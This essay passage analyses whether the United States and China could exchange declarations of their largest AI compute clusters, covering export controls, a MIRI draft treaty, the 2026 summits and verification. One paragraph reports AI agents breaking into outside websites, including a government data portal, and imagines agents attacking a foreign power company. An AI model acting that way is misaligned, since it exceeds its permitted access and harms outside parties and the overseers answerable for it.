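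Declaring even its total computing power could hurt China. American officials would learn from a high total that their export controls leak, and might tighten them, while a low total would show that the controls work and give officials a reason to keep them. Beijing may well prefer to keep the total secret.

The number of Chinese-made chips is sensitive for the same reason. Chinese companies have ordered few of NVIDIA's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy under licence. Bessent thinks this is because China is trying to develop its own chips, which he believes are probably "many years behind", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A declaration that listed chips by type would let his officials check whether he is right.

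The United States has fewer smuggled chips to worry about than China but more very large sites to protect. Attackers can already find most of their addresses. Declarations under the MIRI draft would also include network links, and a diagram of how a site's chips connect might show an attacker which few switches to disable. Both governments could reduce this risk by keeping the diagrams at the site, where inspectors could read but not copy them.

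### Why the leader and the follower want different things

After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead in AI by a year or more and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was talking about sharing AI in general, but a government that believes it is leading also has little reason to reveal how many chips it needed to get there, or to take a step that might lead to limits on itself.

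The effect of those limits would depend on their design. If the parties froze the number of chips each country could own, the United States would keep its advantage and China would remain behind. A cap on training runs would be less favourable to the United States. Companies in both countries have already trained models above the 10^24 FLOP threshold in the MIRI draft's ban, so the United States would lose the chance to keep training better models, although it could still run more copies of the existing ones. China would benefit from such a cap only if it otherwise expected to lose the race.

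The leader also has more to lose if the other side cheats, so it will want more detailed declarations and more inspections. The follower has more reason to conceal its chips, at least when its rival controls the supply of the best ones. This is awkward for negotiators, because the United States would demand the most detail about the chips that China least wants to discuss.

A lead can make talks easier, though. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argues that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him "more leeway" to approve discussions on AI (AFP, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). This is consistent with Trump's reluctance to disclose information, since discussing shared risks reveals much less than listing chips.

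### Talks and proposals from 2024 to September 2026

American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, following a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi the year before. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American "restrictions and pressure". China would raise the restrictions again in any negotiation over a registry.

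In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was useful, but it was easy to make because neither government had to reveal anything or let the other check its compliance. Declaring their largest compute clusters would require them to do both.

In November 2025 China's president, Xi Jinping, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that could write governance rules and help make AI a "public good", according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The United States rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies. China launched the organisation in July 2026 with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan.

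The new organisation could in principle receive declarations, but no major Western democracy has joined it. Some of its members are also wary of the kind of treaty a registry would support. Roytburg reports that Pakistan warned the UN Security Council in September against safety measures that become "instruments of denial of technology". The MIRI draft treaty would deny chips to countries that refused to join it.

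Calls to slow AI development also came from the United States in 2026, including a July letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. He also argued that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on chip sales. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry accused him of "fearmongering" and that the state-run Global Times called his plan a "Cold War playbook".

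The two halves of Amodei's position are hard to combine in a registry, because the United States would be asking China to report exactly how many chips it has while trying to stop it from getting them. The United States could still offer to loosen its restrictions in exchange. China might declare its clusters if it could then buy better chips, and Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. But the United States would have to be willing to sell those chips, and in November Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling it none.

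Amodei suggested a more gradual approach to the Security Council on 23 September. Governments would begin with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify each other's commitments. This might create some trust, but it would not lead naturally to a registry. A small cluster can be enough to run a model that gives dangerous biological advice, so counting large clusters would do little to enforce the ban.

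### David Sacks and the problem of verification

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, dismissed the idea of a joint slowdown. He said that China had already rejected one and that the United States could not rely on Chinese promises as it had relied on Soviet ones during the Cold War. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, the Associated Press reported.

Sacks has a strong case about small hidden clusters and about what declared chips are computing. But his claim goes too far as an objection to listing the largest clusters, because satellites can find most of them and inspectors could count the chips inside.

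Inspectors would need permission to enter the clusters. American inspectors could not enter Soviet missile bases until the INF Treaty allowed it. Inspectors lack access to clusters today partly because there is no agreement, so the lack of access is a weak argument against negotiating one.

Sacks' larger worry is that a slowdown China secretly ignored would "hand the whole ball game to China". An exchange of lists carries much less of this risk, because neither country would have to slow down. A false Chinese list would not set American companies back. American planners who believed it might underestimate China, but they could keep using their own intelligence and treat the list as one more piece of evidence.

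The Chinese have their own condition. Shortly before the September summit, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States showed that its safety rules worked on its own companies. So each side would like the other to go first. The INF negotiators avoided this problem by having both countries hand over their data when they signed the treaty, and the United States and China could do the same with data on their clusters.

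### The Washington and Shenzhen summits

At the September summit, the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI, with the next round in November. Lonergan points out that these steps are not arms control because they include no enforcement or verification. They also leave each country free to build whatever it likes.

Also that month, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals on military AI, which Reuters described in *US, China security experpts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, carried by The Straits Times. Sisson wants only humans to be able to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, a military hotline, and a shared definition of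 "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words for very different levels of automation. These proposals are safeguards on what military AI may do, though some secondary reports wrongly describe them as a plan for a registry. Neither government had publicly endorsed them at the time.

VOA reported that the incident channel was still not operating by mid-November and that officials relied on direct contact. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Companies could share these methods without revealing where their chips were.

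Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, a few days after the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. In its account of the meeting, China promised closer cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because AI might be "too super". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

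Bessent then said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua reported a more general remark by Xi, that the two countries should keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). None of the written statements from the meeting includes the promise about military decisions (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

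The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to a Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In September, Yuyuantantian (玉渊谭天)'s *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* had listed three likely topics, none of which was chips or clusters: agreeing on what counts as a serious risk, deciding which incidents to report and how quickly, and involving more countries in governing AI.

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead this dialogue, and their teams prepared the November round as part of the two countries' trade talks. That could help a registry, because the same officials could exchange export licences for declarations, but a trade dispute could also easily stop the AI talks. The current trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the talks turned to arms control, it would matter that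 China's foreign ministry has a department covering both AI and nuclear weapons, while in the United States several agencies share responsibility for AI.

The military talks suggest that the two countries can be slow to finish even a modest document. In September China announced that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on preventing crises. In early December the memorandum was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi were about to meet for the fourth time that year, in Miami.

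In eight weeks, Trump went from wanting to leave AI alone to promising joint guardrails. This is some reason to think either government's current position could change, though he could change his mind again just as quickly.

### Smaller first steps

Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, agrees that a formal agreement may be nearly impossible but thinks the two countries' leaders could help just by acknowledging that AI endangers both. A few steps are possible between an acknowledgement and a treaty.

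The incident channel is the furthest along, but its value will depend on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. Chinese officials refused to take American calls during the balloon incident of February 2023. Carla Freeman, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins, has argued that no Chinese official will speak to the Americans until the top leaders have decided how to respond, which can take days.

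A working channel might lead to some disclosure about clusters. In 2026 OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had broken into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. If agents running in an American data centre did the same to a Chinese power company, the Chinese government would want to know where they were running and whether anyone had shut them down. To show that the attack was an accident, the United States might have to give details of one site and what its chips had been doing. Officials would at least get some practice at disclosure, though in the middle of a crisis.

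Lonergan recommends judging the September agreements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. A voluntary exchange of cluster lists would be such a measure. It would avoid much of David Sacks' objection because it would need no inspectors, but a government could submit a false list.

Each country could partly check the other's list of its largest data centres against the sites it already knew about. Suppose each named its ten largest, and the other already knew about eight of them. A government that left out one site at random would have an 80% chance of leaving out one that its rival knew about. If it left out two, the chance that its rival knew about at least one would be about 98%. In practice it would leave out the sites it had hidden best, so the chances would be lower, but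 it could never be certain which sites its rival had found.

The staged path in the MIRI draft's paper would go further, with confidential annual reports that include the locations and capacities of data centres. Confidentiality should make it easier for both governments to be candid, and it has little downside because the reports are mainly meant to inform the other government.

Whether the two countries would declare their largest clusters depends heavily on what "capacity" means. China could report each site's electrical power without revealing how many of the chips inside were smuggled or how good its own chips were. But the United States would then learn much less exactly how much computing China has. Because chips are becoming more efficient, 100 MW could mean about 84,000 H100-equivalents at the 2026 ratio for Google's Omaha site, or 229,000 at the ratio projected for 2028. Power figures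 would still be good enough for a first exchange meant to reveal large sites the other side had missed, but they would be too vague to enforce a limit on computing speed.

The reports would also cover which AI systems used which hardware, which is more sensitive than a site's location. A rival that knew where a company kept its best model would know where to try to steal it. The two countries could leave out this information at first and exchange only locations and power. An annual schedule is rather slow given how fast the largest sites grow, so the lists would be more useful if they included sites under construction.

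The main difficulty with the staged path is that an American official who opposes any limit on training has a good reason to oppose the first declaration as well, since it is plainly meant to prepare for limits. Negotiators could address this by making the first exchange stand alone, with no promise of a second stage and a right for either side to stop after a year. A quarrel over Taiwan or tariffs could still end such an exchange as abruptly as the war in Ukraine damaged New START. Even then, each government would have one list from the other, which neither has now.
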